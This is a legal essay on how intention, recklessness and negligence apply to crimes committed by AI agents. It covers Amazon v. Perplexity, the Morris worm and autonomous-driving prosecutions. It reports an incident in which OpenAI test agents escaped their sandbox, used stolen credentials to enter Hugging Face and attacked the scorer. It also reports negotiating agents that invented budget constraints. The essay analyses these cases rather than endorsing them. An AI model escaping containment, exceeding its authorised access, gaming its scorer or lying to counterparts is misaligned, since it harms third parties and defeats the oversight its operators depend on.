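Even if a court treats an AI agent's acts as the user's, the prosecution must still prove the user's own intention. The law treats people as intending both their goal and the means they choose to reach it, even if they regret the means. A man who poisons his aunt for her money intends to kill her, although he would have been just as happy to get the money without killing her. But the user of an AI agent chooses the goal and leaves the means open, so this rule does not settle whether the user intends what the agent does.

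### Direct and oblique intention

A person directly intends a result if it is their aim or a step towards their aim, however unlikely the result is. Someone who shoots at a distant enemy and expects to miss still intends to kill, and a user who tells an agent to break into a bank's computers intends the break-in even if they doubt the agent can do it.

Oblique intention covers results that a person does not aim at but foresees as virtually certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be glad if the crew survived, but he knows that they will not.

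The leading English case is *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury they could infer this intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter because the judge's direction had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. If the defendant did not aim at the result, a jury may find intention only if the result was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised this. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal added that such foresight is strong evidence of intention but is not itself intention, so a jury may still decline to find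 intention.

In the Model Penal Code, purpose corresponds to direct intention, and knowledge of a result to oblique intention. An American jury applying the Code has found knowledge if it finds that the defendant was practically certain of the result, whereas *Matthews* allows an English jury to make the equivalent finding and still decline to find intention. Under the Code, either purpose or knowledge is enough for murder, while offences with an ulterior aim, such as an intent to defraud, usually require purpose.

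### From "stay within the law" to "whatever it takes"

In the pyramid case, the user told the agent to make lots of money. American prosecutors usually charge pyramid schemes as mail or wire fraud, which requires proof of intent to defraud. The table covers different instructions from a user who knows nothing unusual about the agent.

| Instruction | Does the user aim at fraud? | Is the user practically certain of fraud? |
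|---|---|---|
| "Make me lots of money, lawfully, and ask me before you start a business" | No | No |
| "Make me lots of money" | No | No |
| "Make me lots of money, and don't bother me with the details" | No | No |
| "Make me lots of money, whatever it takes" | Only if the user meant to include fraud | No |
| "Make me lots of money, even if you have to break the law" | Arguable, since the user has no particular crime in mind | No |
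| "Make me lots of money, and cheat people if honest methods fail" | Yes, on a condition | Only if honest methods are bound to fail |
| "Set up a pyramid scheme" | Yes | Yes, if the agent usually does as it is told |

Telling an agent to cheat people if honest methods fail is the first instruction that clearly amounts to direct intention. The condition does not negate that intention. In *Holloway v United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who meant to hurt drivers only if they resisted had the intent to cause death or serious harm that the statute required. Section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code has a similar rule, with an exception for conditions that remove the harm the offence is meant to prevent.

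A user who tells the agent to break the law if necessary has accepted crime in general, but the prosecution must prove the fault element of a particular offence. The agent might evade tax, sell stolen goods or trade without a licence. A prosecutor would argue that the user's purpose included every crime that makes money, while the defence would say that the user was thinking only of street trading without a permit. Intention is even harder to infer from "whatever it takes", because people often say it without meaning crime. A jury would have to consider the context, such as whether the user had removed the agent's safeguards or given it other people's passwords.

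The wording of a broad instruction has little effect on whether any particular means is certain, because the agent still has many to choose from. The user's knowledge of the task and the agent matters more. A user who asks the agent to turn £100 into £10,000 by Friday, knowing that no honest method could do it, comes close to oblique intention, however politely the request is worded. A user who knows that nine of the agent's last ten runs ended in fraud knows that fraud is very likely, but the law does not treat that as practical certainty, so this user may be reckless instead.

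Foreseeability is a looser standard than knowledge, but lawyers sometimes use it when discussing knowledge. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, separates three scenarios: a user who orders a hack, a user who gives vague instructions, and an agent whose conduct nobody anticipated. For the vague instructions, it suggests that courts may ask whether the unauthorised access was foreseeable enough to satisfy the requirement of knowledge or intention. Under the definitions in *Woollin* and the Code, no degree of foreseeability would be enough. A result is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated it, whereas knowledge requires that the defendant was in fact practically certain of it.

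A user can also learn what the means are after the agent has started work, for example if Krook's user discovers the pyramid scheme but leaves the agent running and keeps taking the money. The defence could argue that leaving the agent running is only an omission, but under English law a person who accidentally creates a danger must take reasonable steps against it once they become aware of it. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who woke to find that his cigarette had set fire to his mattress and simply moved to another room.

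Running many agents raises a different difficulty. Suppose that each run of an agent has a 1% chance of turning to fraud, independently of the others. If a company starts 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one will turn to fraud is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. Read literally, the Code's definition of knowledge covers the company. But a firm that builds a long tunnel may be almost as certain that some worker will die, and we don't generally consider its directors murderers. It makes more sense to treat both companies as taking a risk and ask whether the risk was justified, which is the test for recklessness. Courts have not settled how this test applies to a company that runs thousands of agents.

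### What hacking law requires a person to intend

Hacking offences illustrate these definitions because they have separate fault elements for access, authorisation and damage. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers any "protected computer", in practice almost any computer connected to the internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) applies several CFAA offences to the Hugging Face intrusion. The table compares the relevant offences with section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

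| Offence | Fault as to access | What else the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it | The defendant obtained information |
| CFAA (a)(4) | Knowing access without authorisation, or beyond it | Intent to defraud, and something of value obtained through the fraud |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | None; the defendant must knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intentional damage without authorisation |
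| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless damage |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised | The defendant caused a computer to perform a function |

In 1986, Congress changed the CFAA's fault element for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained in its report that the conduct or result must have been the person's "conscious objective", which is almost the Model Penal Code's wording for purpose. If courts follow the report, even someone who was practically certain that an agent would enter another company's computers would not have intended the access.

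The Justice Department's charging policy, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), adds its own requirement that prosecutors show the defendant knew, when the access took place, "the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". The defendant does not need to know the law, but someone who does not know that any access is taking place can hardly be aware of the facts that make it unauthorised.

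A person commits the British offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to secure access that they know would be unauthorised, whether or not they succeed. Under section 1(2), the intent need not be directed at any particular computer, program or data. A user who tells an agent to get into any company's payroll system is therefore guilty once the agent starts trying, even if the user never learns which companies it tried.

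### Who gains access, and with whose permission

When an AI agent accesses a computer, a court may have to decide whose access it is. The leading American decision, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is a civil case, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) uses the same words for civil claims and crimes. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, which includes an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for a user. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to send the identifying label that would have let Amazon block the Assistant, and that Amazon sued in November 2025.

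On 9 March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook users had agreed to the company's service. Under that approach, a customer's permission does not authorise the agent once the website has refused.

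At the June appeal hearing, the judges kept returning to who was doing what. According to a Stockopedia report, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside without answering Hinderaker's question. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's central statement that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The court treated the shopper as the person who accessed Amazon.

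Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon, so the court held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

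The court did not decide whether a customer can authorise an agent against a website's wishes, because it had already found that Perplexity did not access Amazon. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for shoppers, who are now the ones accessing Amazon. The court says only, in a footnote, that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

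Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, favours a test borrowed from physical trespass. Someone given an account holder's password has authority only while acting as the account holder's agent, just as a neighbour given a key to feed the cat may enter to do that but not to search the desk. Applied to software, this test would make an AI agent's access unauthorised as soon as the agent went beyond the job its user had given it. A user who did not know this had happened would not be guilty, because they would not have intended unauthorised access.

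On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). At the latest reported stage, Amazon has amended its complaint. It now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by data from Perplexity's own servers, and relies more on contract law than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so evidence against that finding could revive the hacking claim.

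### Intention in the Hugging Face intrusion

*Amazon v. Perplexity* helps a prosecutor of OpenAI on only one element, access. If an AI agent is a tool, its access belongs to whoever is using it, and at Hugging Face OpenAI was the user as well as the developer. The agents did not go through a customer's browser. OpenAI also could not argue that anyone had given permission, because the agents got in with stolen credentials. A court could therefore find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorisation and obtained information, and the case would depend on whether it did so "intentionally".

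OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into software, but only the targets inside the test, and the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness. These instructions belong near the top of the table for the pyramid case. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes the agents as doing what people had asked, achieving a goal "by any means necessary", but the investigators' account of the instructions contradicts this. No published evidence suggests that entering Hugging Face was any employee's conscious objective.

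The published facts also do not establish practical certainty. When staff restarted the tests on 7 July, they knew that agents had escaped before, but no one had yet seen one attack another company, so staff were at most aware of a risk.

The British offence leads to the same result. OpenAI's staff caused computers to perform functions with intent that agents should gain access to programs, but these were programs in OpenAI's own test, which it had every right to attack. It would not matter under section 1(2) that no one had Hugging Face in mind. It would matter that no one intended any access that they knew to be unauthorised. (An English court would also need a link with the United Kingdom, such as a defendant or a target computer there.)

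Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for liability at a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026. Johnson reports that Ohm suggested taking any of the long accounts of the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, Ohm said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". This fairly describes the evidence, given what some of the agents wrote about their own lack of permission. But the replacement also adds the one element the prosecution lacks, a person who knew what was happening.

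The same exercise gives a different answer for Anthropic. Techdirt notes that in some of the company's tests, the instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. An employee who honestly believed those instructions would not have known the facts that made the access unauthorised. Ohm's substitution is thus a good way to find out whether an agent's conduct would have been criminal in a human, but it cannot show that a human committed the crime. It does show that a company may be in a much better legal position when it delegates a task to software instead of staff.

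Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, takes the opposite view to Ohm. "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," he told Johnson. He also doubted that rewriting the Act for AI agents would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Under the Act's present wording, Bailey is right about the offences that require intentional access.

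Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, offers the first of two arguments for getting round the problem. Kajunju thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do, and that any repetition is at least "knowing". This is mistaken, because a company that has read the reports knows that its agents can break out, but to meet a knowledge requirement it must know what will happen, or is happening, on the particular occasion. Repetition makes the risk more obvious, and if agents escaped nearly every time a company ran a certain test, knowing that they could escape would come close to knowing that they would.

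Cohen and colleagues look instead to subsection (a)(5)(B), which they say includes a recklessness standard. They argue that a company could face charges if it disabled safeguards on a model built to exploit software and left it some connection to the outside. But the recklessness standard applies only to the damage. The defendant must first have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, and that element is missing here too. The prosecution would also have to prove damage, which the CFAA defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying four code repositories does not obviously meet that definition.

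### The Morris worm

Cohen and colleagues draw support from *United States v. Morris* (1991), a case about a program that did more than its author wanted. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. He designed it to spread widely while using little computing time, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. Because an administrator could have blocked the worm by faking a positive result, Morris had it copy itself one time in seven even when the result was positive. The worm checked the same computers far more often than he expected, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

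Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but the appeals court held that "intentionally," in the version of the CFAA then in force, applied to the access, not to the damage that followed. Morris had written the worm to enter computers on which he had no account by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in an email program and a directory service. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

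Morris therefore intended the means and misjudged their scale. OpenAI's staff did not intend the entry at all, so his conviction is a weak precedent for charging the company. The cases would be closer if Morris had tested his worm on a sealed network and it had escaped through an unknown flaw. The 1991 ruling would not have been enough to convict him then, because he would not have intended to access any outside machine. The other decision that Cohen and colleagues cite, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limitation. The court allowed a civil claim to proceed over a remote update that accidentally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

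*Morris* would be much more useful against a user who orders one intrusion and whose agent carries out fifty. If a user tells an agent to enter a rival's network and the agent also disables part of it, the user intended the unauthorised access, and the prosecution need only prove recklessness about the damage.

### What the FBI and the Justice Department have said

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, before the intrusion, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". An executive order cannot change the elements of an offence. This wording also fits a user who orders a crime much better than a company whose test goes wrong.

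Officials were cautious once the incidents became public. Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reported on 27 September that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation. At a congressional hearing that month, FBI director Kash Patel told Senator Josh Hawley that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it could not punish people who had created something lawfully if a criminal then took it and changed it. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying that the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". As of early December 2026, there is no public record of criminal charges against OpenAI or the other companies over these intrusions.

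Patel's standard is narrower than the law. Under the CFAA, it doesn't matter why a model was created, so a person who directs an ordinary commercial agent into someone else's computer commits the offence even if the developer meant no harm. Patel's example of a criminal who alters a lawful model also has little relevance to Hugging Face, where no outsider was involved.

Prosecutors' choices also depend on more than the elements of the offence. Techdirt quotes a TechCrunch article suggesting that the Justice Department might have been keener to bring charges if the agents had hit critical infrastructure, or if a Chinese company had built them. Techdirt itself says that the lack of serious damage helps the companies. The lack of damage may well influence a prosecutor, although the basic offence of obtaining information does not require any.

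### Reading intention from behaviour

When no human had the intention, one response is to look for it in the agent's behaviour. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that intention in law has never depended only on what goes on in someone's mind. Courts enforce a contract if a party's words and conduct reasonably conveyed agreement, whatever the party privately thought. Juries infer a defendant's purpose from what the defendant did. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intention, although companies have no minds. They conclude that the legal question should be when it is useful to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, not whether the system can really intend anything. The law would attribute that conduct to the humans or companies behind the AI, without making the AI a legal person.

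Gervais and Nay also propose testing for the signs from which courts infer purpose. In one experiment, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the environment kept breaking, with missing software, refused permissions and files that became corrupted midway. Over fifty trials, they recorded how many approaches the agent tried, how long it persisted, whether it referred to earlier failures and whether it drifted to a different goal. A second experiment examined whether agents negotiating with each other under broad mandates would develop strategies nobody had given them.

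The agents at Hugging Face would do well on such measures. They pursued the flags and then the scorer through one obstacle after another, and some wrote down their reasons. It would be odd to describe this without words such as "aim" and "plan". The difficulty arises when the law attributes the agent's purpose to a human. In the pyramid case, the agent's planning document and its persistence would show a purpose to run the scheme. If the law attributed that purpose to the user, the user would be guilty of fraud whether the instruction was "whatever it takes" or "stay within the law". The user's own state of mind would no longer count, so the law would be imposing liability without fault while calling it intention.

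Gervais and Nay's criminal-law examples don't take them that far either. A jury that infers purpose from conduct is trying to find out what the defendant actually had in mind, and the defendant can rebut the inference with other evidence. Corporate liability is a closer parallel, but *Operational Agency* points out that it still requires a guilty human whose intent the law can attribute to the company. The functional account is more convincing for contracts, where the other party has relied on what the agent did. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay themselves favour a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences.

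*Operational Agency* makes a more modest proposal, in which courts would examine three features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. The system's goal-directedness would serve as a proxy for intent, its capacity for prediction as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A graph would then trace how each developer, user and AI system contributed to the harm, so a court could divide responsibility among the humans. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a team of other agents that copy masses of copyrighted material.

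This is useful for organising evidence. Records of what an agent was optimising for can show what its developer rewarded during training. If a developer had rewarded a trading agent for profits from spoofing, and kept doing so after seeing where the profits came from, the agent's goal-directedness would be good evidence of the developer's purpose. Records of an agent's predictions can also help show what a user knew. If the agent wrote in its plan that early members would be paid from later members' fees, and the user opened the plan and approved it, the prosecution has proof that the user knew this.

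But an agent's prediction can serve as a proxy for human foresight only if a human saw it. If the user never opened the agent's plan, the plan does not show what the user knew. At OpenAI, the agents' written reasoning contained many warnings, but the monitors that would have read it were not running. A court that treated the agents' foresight as that of OpenAI's staff would therefore again be convicting people for thoughts they never had. The third feature, safety architecture, is better evidence of a human's state of mind, because people decide which safeguards to install and which to switch off. Those decisions are weak evidence of whether anyone wanted the intrusion, but much better evidence of what risks they were willing to take.

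## Recklessness and gross negligence

A person who knows of an unjustified risk and takes it anyway is reckless. Many users and developers of AI agents fit this description, since they seldom want an agent to break the law but often know that it might. When nobody intended what the agent did, recklessness is usually a prosecutor's best remaining option. Its main weakness is that fraud and hacking, the crimes an online agent can most easily carry out, usually require a more culpable mental state.

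### The American and English tests

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that an element of the offence exists or will result from the conduct. Ignoring the risk must also be "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation, according to the full text reproduced by UMKC School of Law. The jury judges the deviation by considering the nature and purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew.

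The leading English case is *R v G* (2003). Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* records that two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to some newspapers in the yard behind a shop in the early hours. Neither boy had realised that the fire might spread to the shop, where it did about £1 million of damage. Under the earlier case of *R v Caldwell*, someone who gave no thought to an obvious risk could still be reckless. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the boys' convictions.

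The Crown Prosecution Service's guide *Criminal Damage* sets out the resulting test. A person is reckless about a result if they realise it may happen and it is "unreasonable to take the risk" given what they know of the situation. To be reckless about a circumstance, such as the property belonging to someone else, they must be aware of a risk that it exists. Putting a known risk out of one's mind is no defence. In *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service* (2006), the High Court applied the test and upheld the conviction of a pedestrian who had dashed into the road and damaged a car.

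In both countries, a reckless defendant must actually have been aware of the risk, but the jury decides whether the risk was reasonable to take. A developer who sincerely thought the risk reasonable can therefore still be reckless. The English test is wider in one respect, because it does not require a "substantial" risk or a "gross" deviation, so a small risk is enough if there was no good reason to take it.

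### Gross negligence

Gross negligence requires no awareness of the risk. In England it matters mainly for one offence, gross negligence manslaughter, which the House of Lords defined in *R v Adomako* (1994). Adomako was an anaesthetist who failed to notice for several minutes that a patient's oxygen tube had come apart, and the patient died. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the prosecution must prove that:

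- the defendant already owed the victim a duty of care;
- the defendant negligently breached that duty;
- a serious and obvious risk of death was a reasonably foreseeable result of the breach;
- the breach caused the death;
- the breach was so exceptionally bad that it calls for criminal punishment.

A foreseeable risk of serious injury does not meet the third requirement, and even very serious mistakes do not meet the last. The offence cannot apply to the pyramid scheme or the Hugging Face intrusion because nobody died, but it could apply where an agent manages medical equipment or a chemical plant.

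*R v Rose* (2017) would help a developer who tested too little. Rose, an optometrist, did not properly examine the back of a boy's eyes and missed signs of a condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. It held that a jury must judge the foreseeability of death from what was known at the time, not what a proper examination would have revealed. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor could not rely on what a skipped safety test would have shown. The court accepted that failing to act on clear warnings could be enough, so the argument would not protect a developer whose agents had already put lives in danger.

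Negligence, the Model Penal Code's lowest level of fault, requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, as the English standard does. It is not confined to deaths, but few serious offences other than negligent homicide can be committed through negligence alone.

### Dolus eventualis

German law has no category between intention and negligence. Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf explain in *Developments in German Criminal Law* (2021) that it divides what Americans call recklessness in two. A person has *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, if they seriously consider that their conduct may bring about the result and resign themselves to it. If they see the possibility but reasonably trust that the result will not happen, they are only deliberately negligent. This difference matters because conditional intent counts as full intent, whereas German law punishes negligence only where a statute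 says so.

The best-known recent example is a car race in Berlin in 2016. Two drivers sped along the Kurfürstendamm, a busy shopping street, and ran several red lights. One entered a junction at 160 km/h or more in a 50 km/h zone and killed a driver who had a green light. The regional court convicted both racers of murder. After appeals and a retrial, the Federal Court of Justice upheld one murder conviction and ordered a new trial for the other driver.

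Supporters of the convictions compared the race to Russian roulette because the drivers could neither see the crossing traffic nor stop for it. Opponents replied that someone who expects to win a race also expects to finish it, and that a crash would have endangered the racers too. They also argued that if such drivers had conditional intent to kill, every illegal race that ended safely would be attempted murder.

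Similar arguments would arise over AI agents. A manager who writes "they may break into someone's servers again, but we need the results" has accepted the outcome, unlike one who has closed the known escape routes and reasonably believes the test environment is sealed. OpenAI's published account is closer to the second case. The objection about attempts also applies here, because releasing an agent with a known risk of fraud might count as attempted fraud even if the agent never cheated anyone.

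In hacking cases, the German concept of conditional intent could cover more conduct than American or English law does. A German court could find intention if a company foresaw and accepted that its agents would enter other people's computers, even though this was not its conscious objective.

### How much a person must foresee

Both tests require awareness of a risk that an element of the particular offence will occur, so knowing that agents sometimes break rules is not enough. For example, a user may know that an agent ignores word limits and opens files it should leave alone, but be unaware of any risk that it will injure someone.

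The defendant does not have to foresee how the harm will come about. If the boys in *R v G* had realised that the shop might catch fire, it would not have mattered that they were wrong about how the flames would spread. Gervais and Nay likewise argue that, with AI, awareness of a substantial risk can be enough even if nobody anticipated the specific mechanism. They are less convincing when they stress that developers know their systems may behave unpredictably, because that is true of almost any complex system and does not identify a particular risk.

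The definition of the offence determines how specific the foresight must be. English criminal damage requires awareness of a risk to property belonging to another, but not to any particular item. For inflicting grievous bodily harm under section 20 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, the victim must suffer serious harm, but the defendant need only foresee some harm, according to a practice note from the legal publisher Lexis+.

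In the pyramid case, the relevant risk is that the agent will deceive people for money. Gervais and Nay's negotiation experiment provides some evidence of this risk, because over 100 sessions their agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A user who knew of this result would know that an agent may lie to get a better deal. But human negotiators often bluff about their budgets too, and that is very different from taking people's savings under false pretences. A user who had seen the same agent invent customer reviews or investment returns would have a much weaker defence.

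### When a risk is unjustifiable

A large risk can still be justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's drafter, who wrote that "even substantial risks may be created without recklessness" for a proper purpose. In his example, a surgeon who performs an operation that is very likely to kill the patient is not reckless if the patient has no safer option. Australia's federal Code borrowed the American idea, and the country's Attorney-General's Department notes that whether a risk is unjustifiable is a question of fact.

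The social usefulness of AI agents is therefore relevant, but it justifies only the risks needed to obtain the benefit. OpenAI had a proper purpose in measuring how well its models could attack software, and it could not measure this fully with its usual restrictions in place. That may justify switching off the classifiers that block hacking, but it less easily justifies running the test without the monitors that read the agents' reasoning. A monitor that only alerts staff need not reduce the capability under test, and OpenAI says its current monitors would have given warning before the breach. The prosecution should therefore compare the test with a monitored version of it, rather than with no test at all.

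Who bears the risk also matters. The surgeon's patient stands to benefit from the operation and has normally consented to it, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Neither code mentions consent here, but a jury weighing the purpose of the conduct would be unlikely to ignore it. Private profit is also a lawful purpose, but a weak reason for exposing strangers to fraud. The user who wants "lots of money" would have a weaker justification than a hospital using an agent to find beds for patients.

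### One task or ten thousand

Suppose an agent commits an unlawful act in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the tasks are independent. The chance of at least one unlawful act in *n* tasks is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Tasks | Chance of at least one unlawful act | Expected number of unlawful acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 693 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A user who runs one task takes a 0.1% risk of an unlawful act, but a developer whose agents run 10,000 tasks is almost certain to see at least one. Under the Code, the relevant risk is the one that results from the defendant's conduct. If that conduct is a single decision to release the agent, it makes more sense to add the risks together than to treat each one separately as too small to be substantial, as the developer's lawyer might. A user that runs 10,000 tasks, such as a bank, is in much the same position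 as the developer.

If a court adds up the risks across tasks, it should also add up the benefits. However many tasks the agent runs, it completes 999 lawfully for each one in which it breaks the law. Running more tasks can therefore turn a small risk into a substantial one without making it less justifiable.

The cost of preventing each unlawful act depends on how many tasks the agent performs. Suppose a £50,000 safeguard halves the rate of unlawful acts from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 2,000. For one task, it prevents an average of 0.0005 acts, at a cost of £100 million per act prevented. For 10,000 tasks, it prevents an average of five, at £10,000 each. Omitting the safeguard may therefore be reasonable for a user who runs one task but a gross deviation from reasonable care for a developer whose customers run 10,000 with the same agent.

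The 99.995% figure is correct only if the tasks fail independently, which is doubtful because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that the 10,000 tasks consist of 100 batches of 100, and that each batch has a 0.1% chance of failing as a whole. The expected number of unlawful acts is still ten, but the chance of any occurring falls to 9.5%. The developer will probably see none, but if a batch does fail, a hundred agents will break the law together. The Hugging Face intrusion, which about 700 agents joined, looks more like a batch failure than a set of independent ones.

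Even the single user's 0.1% risk is not always negligible. The Code sets no minimum percentage for a "substantial" risk, and what counts as substantial depends partly on how serious the harm would be. A 0.1% chance that an agent will send a rude email is trivial, but a 0.1% chance of shooting a stranger is not, as when someone aims a revolver with one bullet in its 1,000 chambers and pulls the trigger for fun.

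### What a developer can deny knowing

Recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, so a developer's first defence will often be that it did not know the agent might act as it did. Published incidents and test results make that defence harder to sustain, though some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

| Evidence | What it tends to prove | What the developer can still argue |
|---|---|---|
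| Another company's published incident | Agents of this general kind can do such things | It used a different model or better containment |
| The developer's own system card (its published account of a model's tests and known faults) | The developer knew of the faults described there | The faults were milder, or it had reduced them before release |
| An unpublished internal test | The people who saw the results knew of the danger | The test was artificial, or those who approved the release never saw it |
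| An earlier incident in the same set-up | Staff knew that this system could fail in this way | It had fixed the cause |

System cards also affect users' liability. A business that reads in a model's system card that the model sometimes deceives customers, and then uses it to sell pensions, has the awareness that recklessness requires. A user who never reads the card does not gain that awareness, though deliberately avoiding it raises the separate doctrine of wilful blindness.

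Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. This argument fails where an offence requires knowledge, but it is more persuasive for recklessness, because an AI company that tests hacking agents can hardly claim not to have heard of the Hugging Face intrusion. Mishcon de Reya had made a similar prediction in July, noting the worldwide attention the intrusion had drawn.

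The company's best reply is that it knew what agents in general could do but did not know of a continuing risk in its own system. It had read the reports, identified the flaw that let the other company's agents out and checked that its own system did not have the same flaw. If its staff honestly believed that they had removed the danger, they were not aware of the risk. Under both *R v G* and the Code, this is a good answer even if the belief was unreasonable, in which case the company was at most negligent. If they knew that some risk remained, their precautions would still help to show that taking it was justified.

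A company that read the same reports and changed nothing cannot give this reply. Kajunju's argument therefore holds for such companies, but not as a general rule that every later incident is culpable.

Gervais and Nay go further than Kajunju. They expect courts increasingly to apply a recklessness standard to releases into high-risk fields, and suggest keeping negligence for new industries and capabilities whose risks nobody has yet documented. But documentation only shows that a person could have known about the risk. A jury may readily infer that a leading AI laboratory knew of a widely discussed result, but a shopkeeper who uses an agent to order stock has probably never heard of it.

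In OpenAI's case, the strongest evidence is that staff had found earlier escapes before they restarted the tests on 7 July. This is good evidence that they were aware of a risk of another escape, but weaker evidence that they were aware of a risk to other companies. If the leaders of the response really did not understand the messages between agents, the company's records contained warnings that its decision-makers had not recognized.

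### Drivers who relied on automated driving

American prosecutors have already charged people who relied too heavily on automated systems. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her or predict that she was heading into the car's path. The authorities said Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was looking down at a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another.

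Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, a higher level of fault than the original charge required, but the plea did not hold her responsible for the death.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers, and found that turning off the car's automatic emergency braking had increased the risk. Uber relied on the driver to intervene instead. Vasquez's lawyer argued that, with only one employee in the car, an accident would happen sooner or later. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company.

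The other case concerned a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. Fortune (2023) reports that Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles on 29 December 2019 and ran a red light at 74 mph. It hit a Honda Civic and killed two people. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to two years of probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The case was probably the first US felony prosecution of a driver using such a system.

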